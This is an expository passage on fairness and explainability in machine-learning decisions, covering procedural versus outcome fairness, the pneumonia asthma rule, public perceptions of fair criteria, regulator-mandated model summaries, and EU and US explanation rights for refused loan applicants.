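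A global explanation is not enough to check error rates, because they depend on who would repay. The loan model's error rates could differ even with the same formula and the same 15-point gap in approvals. If every high earner would repay and nobody else would, the model approves 90 percent of the people in group A who would repay but only 60 percent of those in group B. If the people who would repay are exactly those it approves, it makes no errors in either group.

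Procedural fairness requires the model to reach its decisions in the same way whatever group a person belongs to. Mougan and colleagues connect this with a liberal tradition in political philosophy that values equal treatment over equal results. Their example is blind peer review, in which reviewers judge papers without knowing who wrote them. Few people would consider the process unfair just because acceptance rates differed between groups of authors. Equalising the rates might require accepting weaker papers from one group, which would defeat the purpose of blind review.

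A model can also produce equal outcomes for two groups on very different grounds. Suppose that in group A 80 percent have a favoured postcode and 20 percent have low debt, and in group B the figures are reversed. The loan model approves 42 percent of each group, but postcode contributes 15 points in favour of group A and debt contributes 15 points in favour of group B, so the two differences cancel out completely. If the bank stopped considering postcode, it would approve 10 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B. *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity* (2026), which studies medical image models, proposes a cancellation ratio to measure how much of the difference between groups cancels out in the total.

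The best argument for outcome fairness is that an even-handed procedure can pass on an injustice already in its inputs. The loan model applies one rule to everyone and does not use group membership as an input. But if banks originally chose the favoured postcodes because few members of group B lived there, applying the rule consistently would continue the exclusion. The resulting difference between the groups can be measured by comparing their approval rates, without choosing an explanation method.

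Making a model's outcomes fairer can conflict with making its decision process fairer. *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* (2025) found that training a model for equal outcomes led it to favour disadvantaged groups, to offset the advantages of other groups in the data. Training for procedural fairness reduced the bias that the decision process introduced or amplified. When Begley and colleagues corrected their original census model, it closed the gap in outcomes by treating men and women differently, using sex and relationship to offset marital status and other features.

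Making a model less sensitive to race can make its errors less equal between groups. Wang and colleagues tried to reduce racial bias in a hate-speech model by training it on texts with the identity words swapped. The effect on predictions of changing the racial group mentioned in a comment fell by more than 80 percent. But the gap between the two groups in the share of hateful comments the model missed grew from 10 to 18 percentage points.

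Recent measures of procedural fairness compare explanations between groups, but they do not all measure the same thing. Mougan and colleagues train a classifier to predict a person's group from their SHAP values. If it does no better than chance, they find no evidence of unequal treatment. SHAP values add up to the model's output, so any difference in outputs between groups must also appear in the SHAP values. This makes the test stricter than requiring equal approval rates. In the original loan example, the sign of postcode's SHAP value reveals every applicant's postcode, so the classifier would have an AUC of 0.80, where 0.5 is chance, and the model would fail the test.

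*Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024) instead compares the explanations for similar members of the two groups. If similar means having the same income, debt and postcode, the loan model passes perfectly, because group membership is not an input and both people get the same SHAP values. If similarity does not include postcode, the model fails.

*Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026) explains each prediction relative to the typical member of each group with the same true outcome, and measures how much the explanation changes between groups. For a linear score, the change for each feature, before rescaling, is the feature's weight times the difference between its group averages. Any feature that the model uses and whose average differs between groups therefore makes the model appear less fair by this measure, whether or not the feature is relevant to the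 decision.

The disagreement arises because the measures hold different things constant. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, make this choice explicit. They require explanations to have the same distribution in both groups among people who share all task-relevant features. The definition does not count proxies as task-relevant, so someone must decide whether postcode is a proxy or a relevant fact before measuring fairness. They also warn that developers can make explanations look fairer than the model is.

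## Judging whether a criterion is reasonable

A global explanation can show that postcode decides the outcome for a quarter of the loan model's applicants. Judging whether the bank should allow this requires knowledge about lending, neighbourhoods and people that the model does not contain.

### Rules that are clear but make no sense

*The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) distinguishes two complaints that people often treat as one. A model is inscrutable if its rules are too numerous, complex and interdependent for anyone to work through, as with an ensemble of 1,000 trees. It is nonintuitive if people can follow the rule but cannot see why its features should relate to the outcome. For example, "Refuse anyone without a landline" is a clear rule, but most people would wonder what landlines have to do with repaying a loan.

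A good description shows what rules an inscrutable model follows, but it does not make sense of a nonintuitive rule, which requires an explanation of why the rule is what it is. Selbst and Barocas argue that most demands for explanation overlook this, because people expect to recognise a bad rule as soon as they can read it. These people are relying on intuition to judge the rule, usually without noticing.

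People can often judge by intuition whether a criterion is reasonable, but they can also easily make up a convincing story about why a model uses it. One well-known image model, trained to tell wolves from huskies, turned out to rely on snow in the background. Anyone can see that snow is not part of a wolf, and can guess that photographers tend to find wolves in snowy places. While writing about this example, Selbst and Barocas disagreed about which animal had been standing in the snow, and they point out that the story would have been just as convincing if it had been the huskies.

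### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large American project from the mid-1990s that compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. A method that produced readable rules learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression, but the project chose logistic regression. The researchers knew how to correct a network's treatment of asthma, but they worried about what else it might have learned. For example, it might have rated pregnant women as low risk because they, like asthma patients, received extra care.

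Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the project's data on 14,199 patients, 11 percent of whom had died. They fitted an additive model with a curve for each of 46 features and terms for ten pairs of features. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests. It again predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma.

The asthma curve showed what the model did, but not whether it was a mistake. A reader had to know that asthma makes a lung infection more dangerous to suspect a mistake, and had to know how hospitals treated pneumonia patients with asthma to find the cause. Hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Treatment was not among the 46 features, so analyzing the model alone could not have uncovered the reason.

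As a prediction, the rule was correct. The model estimated

P(death | features, the care such patients usually received)

but a doctor who is deciding whether to send someone home needs to know

P(death | features, care at home)

Suppose 5 percent of asthma patients die with intensive care, 25 percent would die at home, and the hospital sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 8 percent. The hospital would send the asthma patients home, and their risk of death would rise fivefold. In lecture slides, Caruana (2022) calls the original model correct for a health insurer, which wants to predict deaths under the usual care, but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

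In an additive model, an expert can easily correct the asthma term by setting it to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk, without changing the other terms. Retraining without the asthma column would be less safe, because the new model might learn the same pattern from wheezing, which is also in the data. How much asthma should raise the risk is a matter of medical judgement, because so few patients with asthma went without intensive care that the data offer little help. The model also lowered the risk for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause but recommend investigating before anyone changes those terms.

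### Tests of reasonableness

The simplest test is whether a feature moves the output in the expected direction. This test catches the asthma rule and also a fall in predicted risk after the age of 100, where the model had very few patients to learn from. In his slides, Caruana proposes constraining that curve so that it never falls. However, an unexpected direction can be right. In a second model, which predicted whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days, a few recent outpatient visits raised the predicted risk, but 100 to 200 visits in a year lowered it. Many of the patients with that many visits were on dialysis and saw hospital staff once or twice a week. Forcing this curve to rise would have made the model worse.

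The test doesn't help when nobody has an expectation about the criterion. Selbst and Barocas imagine that the pneumonia model had relied on skin cancer instead of asthma. Even a specialist might not know how to interpret that.

A stricter test requires a causal account of why the feature predicts the outcome. Doctors need one when they choose a treatment, because they are changing the conditions under which the pattern arose. The requirement is too strict for pure prediction. The pneumonia model gave a lower risk to patients who had no measurement of blood urea nitrogen, a sign of kidney trouble. Skipping the test does not make patients safer, but doctors probably skip it for those who look healthy, so a missing value is informative as long as they keep doing so. A causal account also does not guarantee that people will find the rule sensible, because, as Selbst and Barocas note, the causes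 of human behaviour can be as complex and surprising as any correlation.

Judging a criterion by its relevance to the model's purpose explains why the same asthma rule can suit an insurer but endanger a patient. The result can depend on whether the test is applied to the whole model or to each feature, since a hiring model may predict job performance well even though none of its features has an obvious connection with the job. The test also doesn't assess the purpose itself. Selbst and Barocas describe a lender that uses accurate predictions of default to find people in poorly served areas who will accept overpriced loans. The practice is predatory even though every feature is relevant to the lender's purpose.

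Another test is whether people can change the feature, on the principle that they should answer for their choices and not for their luck. In the loan model, debt passes because an applicant can pay it off. She can also change her postcode by moving house, at great expense, but moving would presumably not make her any more likely to repay. Age fails because nobody can change it, yet a hospital could hardly ignore it when predicting deaths from pneumonia. Selbst and Barocas add that advice on what to change treats the rule as given, and shifts responsibility for a bad outcome from the people who designed the rule to the people it affects.

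Finally, an analyst can check whether the pattern holds in new data. Caruana and colleagues noticed small jumps in risk at ages 67 and 86. They suggested that retirement at around 65 might explain the first, and that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently. But they thought the second jump might be an artefact, and suggested training on another sample to see whether it persisted. This check is worth making because only 11 percent of the unexpected relationships listed in the stroke audit held in later patients.

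The asthma rule, however, would pass this test. Patients with asthma would show the same low death rate in any held-out part of the original data and in new data from hospitals that send such patients to intensive care. Only data on patients who received different care could reveal the danger, and Caruana and colleagues point out that withholding care to collect such data would usually be unethical.

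### Strange criteria that may be discoveries

The hardest criteria to judge are those that hold in new data but make no sense to anyone. Selbst and Barocas discuss a finding that employees who had installed a web browser other than the one supplied with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. An executive at the company involved suggested that these people make active, informed choices. That may be true, or it may be a plausible story made up to fit the finding.

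The legal scholar Pauline Kim would prohibit a model that disadvantages a protected group if nobody can give a sensible explanation of its features. Technical researchers tend to remove patterns that are obviously wrong and keep the rest. According to Selbst and Barocas, both are default rules for cases that people cannot decide by intuition. They object to a general ban on strange criteria because much of the value of machine learning comes from finding patterns that people miss. A ban could also preserve discrimination if the strange feature would have replaced a familiar one that harmed a group more.

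Some strange patterns result from how the data were recorded. The pneumonia model's curve for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, although risk should vary across such a wide range. Caruana and colleagues found that no patient in the data had a recorded rate in that range, apparently because the hospitals had entered every normal rate as zero.

The asthma rule also showed how well intensive care worked. Hospitals could respond by continuing to provide that care, but using the rule to decide whom to send home would have deprived asthma patients of its benefit. So even when a surprising pattern is real, someone has to decide how to use it.

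Selbst and Barocas propose that developers document the choices they make in building a model, so that others can judge it by more than its rules. For a credit model, they would record what the lender chose to predict (defaults or profit, for example), which data and features it considered and rejected, what constraints it faced, and whether staff review the model's refusals.

They illustrate this with a lender whose model uses social media data and disadvantages Black applicants. Asked what social media has to do with credit, the engineer can only answer that the two are connected in the data. But the records might show that her team had tried the model without the social media data and found a larger racial disparity, which would be a good reason to use it. Or they might show that more obvious features worked equally well but cost too much to collect, which would be a debatable reason.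 Nobody could learn either from the model itself. Similarly, nobody can tell from the loan model's formula whether the bank ever tried a version without postcode.

Selbst and Barocas accept that some models will be hard to judge even with full records. Because the developer writes those records, an auditor may want to repeat the most important comparisons, which requires the training data as well as query access to the model.

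### How people judge criteria

Members of the public also have views on which criteria are acceptable. In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) asked 576 Americans whether it was fair to use each of ten kinds of information that COMPAS collects to decide who could go free on bail. These are the answers of the 196 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The others, from a more representative panel, ranked the features similarly but agreed with each other less.

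| Information about the defendant | Share who called it fair |
|---|---|
| Current charges | 95% |
| Own criminal history | 94% |
| Substance abuse | 68% |
| Stability of work and housing | 62% |
| Personality | 46% |
| Attitudes to crime | 40% |
| Safety of the neighbourhood | 30% |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 26% |
| Social life and free time | 23% |
| Education and behaviour at school | 21% |

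Respondents also rated each feature on eight properties, using a seven-point scale. Relevance mattered most, with each extra point multiplying the odds of calling a feature fair by 2.47, or by more than 200 from the lowest rating to the highest. The odds rose by a factor of 1.29 per point for causing the outcome (about 4.6 over the whole scale) and 1.18 per point for being under the person's control (about 2.7). The two properties concerning discrimination, whether using the feature would harm protected groups and whether membership of such a group could cause the feature, had no significant effect once the analysis included the other properties.

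People disagreed widely about the properties, especially about cause and effect. Yet a single formula predicted 88 percent of the Mechanical Turk workers' fairness judgements from their own ratings of the properties. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that people mostly reason the same way but differ about the facts. If so, better evidence could settle some disputes. Their conclusion is plausible but not certain, because someone who dislikes a criterion may call it irrelevant for that reason.

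That survey described features without showing how a model used them. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) showed 160 people the predictions of a logistic regression trained on COMPAS data. Each person rated the fairness of six predictions with one of four kinds of explanation. One global kind listed the weight of every feature, and the other gave the share of past defendants in each category who had the predicted outcome. One local kind described which changes would reverse the prediction, and the other gave the outcomes of similar defendants. Half of the participants saw predictions from a model trained on adjusted data, which reduced the weight on being African American from 0.177 to −0.036.

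Participants rated the adjusted model as fairer. They gave lower ratings to predictions that a change of race alone would have reversed in the original model, and local explanations made this difference larger. Only 23 of about 1,000 test cases were of this kind, all close to the borderline between the two predictions. A list of weights shows that race has a small influence, but a reader would have to calculate whose predictions a change of race would reverse.

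Participants' ratings also depended on their prior views. The one-third of participants who considered the use of race fair or were neutral about it did not rate the original model as less fair than the adjusted one. People who already trusted machine learning gave especially high ratings when they saw global explanations. Some of the differences between explanation styles were only marginally significant, but the effect of prior views fits the survey. An explanation can reveal that a model uses race, and readers then judge by their own standards whether that is fair.

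A higher fairness rating is an improvement only if the model is fair enough to justify it. Many studies have measured only the ratings, with mixed results. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a systematic review, cites one study in which transparency raised perceived fairness and another in which it made no significant difference.

More recent experiments have used models with known biases. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues showed local explanations of loan decisions to 818 people without expertise in machine learning (*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, 2025). The better people understood a biased model, the more bias they saw and the less they trusted it. Making the model fairer raised trust by 0.44 standard deviations. But changing the display so that people noticed less bias also raised trust, by 0.19 standard deviations, although the model was as biased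 as before and people understood it about as well. A bank that tests its explanations by asking customers whether they trust the model could therefore choose the display that best hides the model's bias.

Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, tested an extreme case with 83 people. Their model predicted that Black men would fail the American bar exam and that everyone else would pass. It was right 93.7 percent of the time, while predicting a pass for everyone would have been right 94.8 percent of the time. All participants saw eight candidates' profiles, the model's predictions and a note on who had built it. A second group also saw accuracy figures, and a third saw those figures plus charts of each candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates. All this information was correct, but none of it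 revealed the model's rule.

The third group agreed with the model 82.6 percent of the time, compared with 69.5 percent for the other two, and trusted it more than the first group did. In the first group, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender, and the share was lower in the groups that saw more. The sample was small, and of four ratings of fairness and bias, only the one about race differed significantly between groups. Nobody fully worked out how the model decided. A faithful global explanation would have fitted into one sentence, but Correll and colleagues deliberately left it out of all three displays. Their results are therefore a warning about giving people accurate information about a model without describing its criteria.

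## What regulators and courts can ask for

A regulator often sees only a short summary of a lender's model, because the model is too large to study in full or the lender wants to keep it secret. In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) ask which summary the regulator should demand, and when banning complex models would be better.

### Summaries aimed at a particular harm

In their theory, the regulator and the lender act in turn:

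1. The regulator picks a few features and sets the coefficients they must have in a linear regression of the lender's scores on those features.
2. The lender may then build any model whose scores meet that condition.

The lender wants the smallest possible squared error in predicting repayment. The regulator also wants something else, such as a smaller group gap. Blattner and colleagues prove that the lender's best response is

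f(x) = β · x_S + r(x)

Here x_S denotes the chosen features, β the required coefficients, and r the part of the lender's preferred model that the regression does not capture. The regulator controls only the first term, so r stays as the lender wants it.

Most explanation tools are designed to preserve as much information as possible about a model's average behaviour. A one-feature summary of the loan model made this way would include only income. Income contributes nothing to the 15-point gap between the groups' average scores, so a condition on income cannot narrow that gap.

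Blattner and colleagues prove that the best features for a summary to report are those that best predict the difference between the model the lender wants and the model the regulator wants. When the regulator is concerned about a gap between groups, these are the features that best predict which group a person belongs to, such as postcode.

Suppose the bank treats the loan model's output of 1 or 0 as a score and approves anyone above 0.5. A regression of the scores on postcode gives a coefficient of 0.25, and the regulator requires it to be zero. The bank can comply most easily by adding 0.125 to every score from an unfavoured postcode and subtracting 0.125 from every other score. Both groups then average 0.375, but nobody's decision changes. For example, a high earner with high debt scores 0.875 in a favoured postcode and is still approved, but scores 0.125 in an unfavoured one and is still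 refused. The gap in approvals remains 15 points, so a regulator who cares about approvals should ask for a summary of approvals. Blattner and colleagues expect similar results for decisions, but their proofs cover only scores.

### When a ban on complex models works better

If the regulator allows only simple models, it can see and dictate the whole rule, but the predictions become less accurate. Let f_L and f_R be the models that the lender and the regulator would each choose without any limits. When the two want different predictions for the same population, a complex model with a summary is better for the regulator exactly when

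min_β E[(f_L − f_R − β · x_S)²] < min_β E[(f_R − β · x_T)²]

S is the set of features in the summary, and T is the set in the simple model. The left side is the part of the disagreement that the summary misses. The right side is the error from approximating the regulator's ideal model with a simple formula. Simple models are therefore better for the regulator if the disagreement is large and hard to summarise, or if a simple formula comes close to the ideal model. If the regulator and the regulated party differ only in which population they care about, the regulator needs neither a ban nor a summary, because a flexible model with enough data can be accurate for both populations.

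Blattner and colleagues tested the theory on about 300,000 credit-bureau files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012. They trained boosted trees with 518 features on more than 200,000 of the files and used the rest for testing. The lender approved anyone whose predicted chance of repayment was at least 85 percent. The researchers inferred from names and addresses who belonged to an ethnic or racial minority. Each summary covered five features.

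| Model | Gap in approvals | Gap in average scores | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, no constraint | 4.55 points | 10.1 points | 0.0934 |
| Complex, general summary | 0.87 points | 4.6 points | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted summary | 0.04 points | 4.0 points | 0.1031 |
| Five features, lender's choice | 1.79 points | 6.2 points | 0.1103 |
| Five features, regulator's choice | 1.00 point | 3.5 points | 0.1142 |

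The paper's introduction states that a simple model reduces the approval gap by only 1.0 point, but the results table shows that a simple model leaves a gap of 1.0 to 1.8 points, a reduction of about 3 points. Both complex models with a summary still have smaller approval gaps and errors than either simple model.

The near-zero gap under the targeted summary applies only to the 85 percent threshold. Average scores still differed by 4.0 points, so a lender that used a different threshold might have a larger gap in approvals.

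The simple models were also weak baselines. A linear regression on all 518 features had an error of 0.0959, close to that of the unconstrained trees. A logistic regression on a single commercial credit score had an error of 0.1031, the same as the complex model with the targeted summary. Much of the simple models' disadvantage therefore came from limiting them to five features, although a regression with 518 weights would also be hard to read.

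In a second test, the regulator cared about losses in a recession. The targeted summary was hardly better than the general one, with a recession error of 0.1555 compared with 0.1564 for the general summary and 0.1778 for the unconstrained model. Both summaries mostly covered past credit problems, because these predicted both ordinary defaults and the ones the regulator feared.

The theory assumes a lender who wants only accurate predictions. A lender who wanted to exclude a group could do so through features the summary leaves out. The regulator must also know in advance which problems to look for, since a summary designed to show a gap between groups may not reveal other problems.

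### What a refused applicant can demand

The Court of Justice of the European Union gave the most detailed European ruling on such explanations in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The information it sent her even suggested that her credit standing was very good.

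The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this as a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The person must be able to understand which of her data the company used. The Court added that telling her how far different data would have changed the result may be enough.

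A global explanation would rarely meet this standard alone. Income has the highest importance score in the loan model, but it did not count against a high earner with high debt and an unfavoured postcode. She needs to know that either low debt or a favoured postcode would have got her the loan. A surrogate such as "approve if income is high" can be even more misleading, because that rule would have approved her.

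The Austrian court also wanted the woman to be able to check the explanation. Its expert proposed giving her the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after her own. Dun & Bradstreet claimed that this would reveal a trade secret. The Court of Justice ruled that a company making such a claim must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. It also ruled that Austria could not keep a general rule that denied access whenever access would reveal a trade secret.

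In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B require a lender who refuses credit to give the applicant the specific principal reasons, or to tell her that she can ask for them. Under the regulation's official commentary, a lender with a points system may name the factors on which she scored furthest below the average applicant. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against her.

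The European and American approaches can produce different explanations for the same person. In the points version of the loan model, high income is worth two points, and low debt and a favoured postcode are worth one each. An applicant with none of these is one point below average on income and half a point below on each of the others, so an American lender could list income first among its reasons for refusing her. Under the European approach, an explanation of how different data would have changed the result would show that a high income alone would not have got her the loan.

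A newer right, in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, also covers decisions that people help make. A person can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. High-risk uses under the Act include assessing creditworthiness.

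Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date, but it is unclear whether loan applicants can rely on it before 2 December 2027, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) postponed the rules for classifying credit-scoring systems as high-risk until that date. Systems already in use by then come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private bank that keeps its old credit model could therefore avoid the new duty for years, but the GDPR would still apply to its fully automated decisions.

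### What bank supervisors expect

Bank supervisors have to consider whether a model could endanger the bank as well as its customers. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) reviews guidance from five countries for the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements. Few of the documents mention explainability by name, but they generally require banks to document a model's logic, understand its limits and have independent staff validate it. A model that nobody can explain may receive a higher risk rating, which brings stricter requirements that such a model is less able to meet.

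Models from outside suppliers are especially hard to explain. In a British survey cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, half of the respondents said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, because other companies had supplied the models. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates considers a supplier's model unfit for use unless the bank using it fully understands it. Japanese guidance instead lets banks validate such a model with the best information available.

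Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that current explanation methods can misrepresent a model, and that a small change in the data can produce a very different explanation. An explanation may also not hold for a wider population. There is no generally accepted test of whether an explanation is correct or complete, and a developer can manipulate a model so that its explanations mislead.

They make several proposals for supervisors:

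- Require banks to use more than one explanation method, with higher standards for riskier uses.
- Ask developers to justify a complex model by showing how much better it performs than a simpler one.
- Consider allowing a model that falls slightly short of the explanation standards if it performs clearly and significantly better than simpler models. The bank would then have to test its stability, monitor its outputs, strengthen human oversight and be ready to stop using it quickly.
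- Limit complex models that calculate a bank's required capital to certain types of exposure, or set a stricter minimum for the results.

The last proposal protects the bank more than its customers, because extra capital can absorb losses from a bad risk estimate but does not help someone the model wrongly refused. Allowing exceptions for good performance is also risky, because an accurate model can still be dangerous to use, like the one with the asthma rule. Requiring several explanation methods may produce conflicting rankings, so supervisors need to specify what each method should measure.

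American supervisors have since withdrawn some of the guidance that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced guidance from 2011. The Federal Reserve issued it in April 2026 with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC also withdrew a 2021 handbook and 1997 instructions for examining credit-scoring models. In the handbook, it had told examiners to assess whether banks considered explainability when rating their models' risk.

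The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, it excludes generative and agentic AI but covers other AI models, which would include typical credit models. But regreport.info's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes the FDIC as saying that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism", so supervisors cannot use this guidance to force a bank to provide a global explanation. A statute separately requires lenders to give refused applicants reasons.

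### What each level of access can establish

An overseer who receives only an explanation depends on the bank's honesty and its choice of method. The bank could truthfully report that "approve if income is high" matches 87.5 percent of its decisions, and the overseer would see no sign of the gap between groups. Access to the model itself removes some of this dependence:

| Question | Submitted explanation | Query access | Full access |
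|---|---|---|---|
| How large is the group gap? | An estimate, if the bank reports fidelity for each group | An estimate from a random sample of applicants | The same estimate, because the gap depends on who applies |
| Does a feature ever change a decision? | No proof | Proof if she finds an example, but no proof of the opposite for a large model | Proof either way for a decision tree, but not always feasible for a neural network |
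| Does the model have a special rule for rare cases? | Only if the bank reports it | Likely to find it if she tests enough cases | Visible in a small tree, but possibly hidden in a large model |
| Why did the bank choose these criteria? | The bank's own account | No evidence | Evidence only if access includes the training data and development records |

The number of queries an audit needs depends mainly on the question it has to answer. For the loan model, 1,100 random applicants from each group are enough to measure the gap in approval rates to within about 4 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence. Narrowing the margin to 1 point takes about 17,600 from each group.

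If the model could be any function, an overseer cannot infer anything about its decisions on some applicants from its decisions on others. No method of choosing queries can then measure an approval rate with far fewer queries than a random sample. But an overseer who knows the model's form may need very few. If the score is a weighted sum of 500 features, she can recover it in 501 queries, one for a reference case and one for each feature changed alone. If the model uses only a few of its features, she can also use few queries by applying the halving search that Boix-Adserà describes.

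Rare rules take more. If a rule affects a share p of applicants, the chance of missing it in n random tests is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The chance that n random tests all miss a flaw affecting a fraction p of applicants falls below 5 percent when n reaches about 3/p. If the overseer changes the group entry for 3,000 random applicants and no decision changes, she can be 95 percent confident that the entry affects the decision for fewer than about one applicant in 1,000. To lower that limit to one in a million, she would have to test about three million applicants. Large flaws are easier to find, and querying alone found nearly all of those in the stroke models.

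Full access doesn't help if the bank shows the overseer a different model from the one it uses. To check, she can run past applications through the model and compare its outputs with the decisions those applicants received. If the two models give different results for 1 percent of applicants, a random sample of 300 past decisions has a 95 percent chance of including at least one that doesn't match. This works best if she gets the decisions from the applicants, since the bank could alter its own records.

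The overseer also needs information from outside the model, such as which group each applicant belongs to. Since July 2026 the amended AI Act has let companies process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but it does not require every company to look for bias. Data protection authorities in the EU can demand all the information they need for their work. A refused applicant cannot, and must ask an authority or a court to examine the model.
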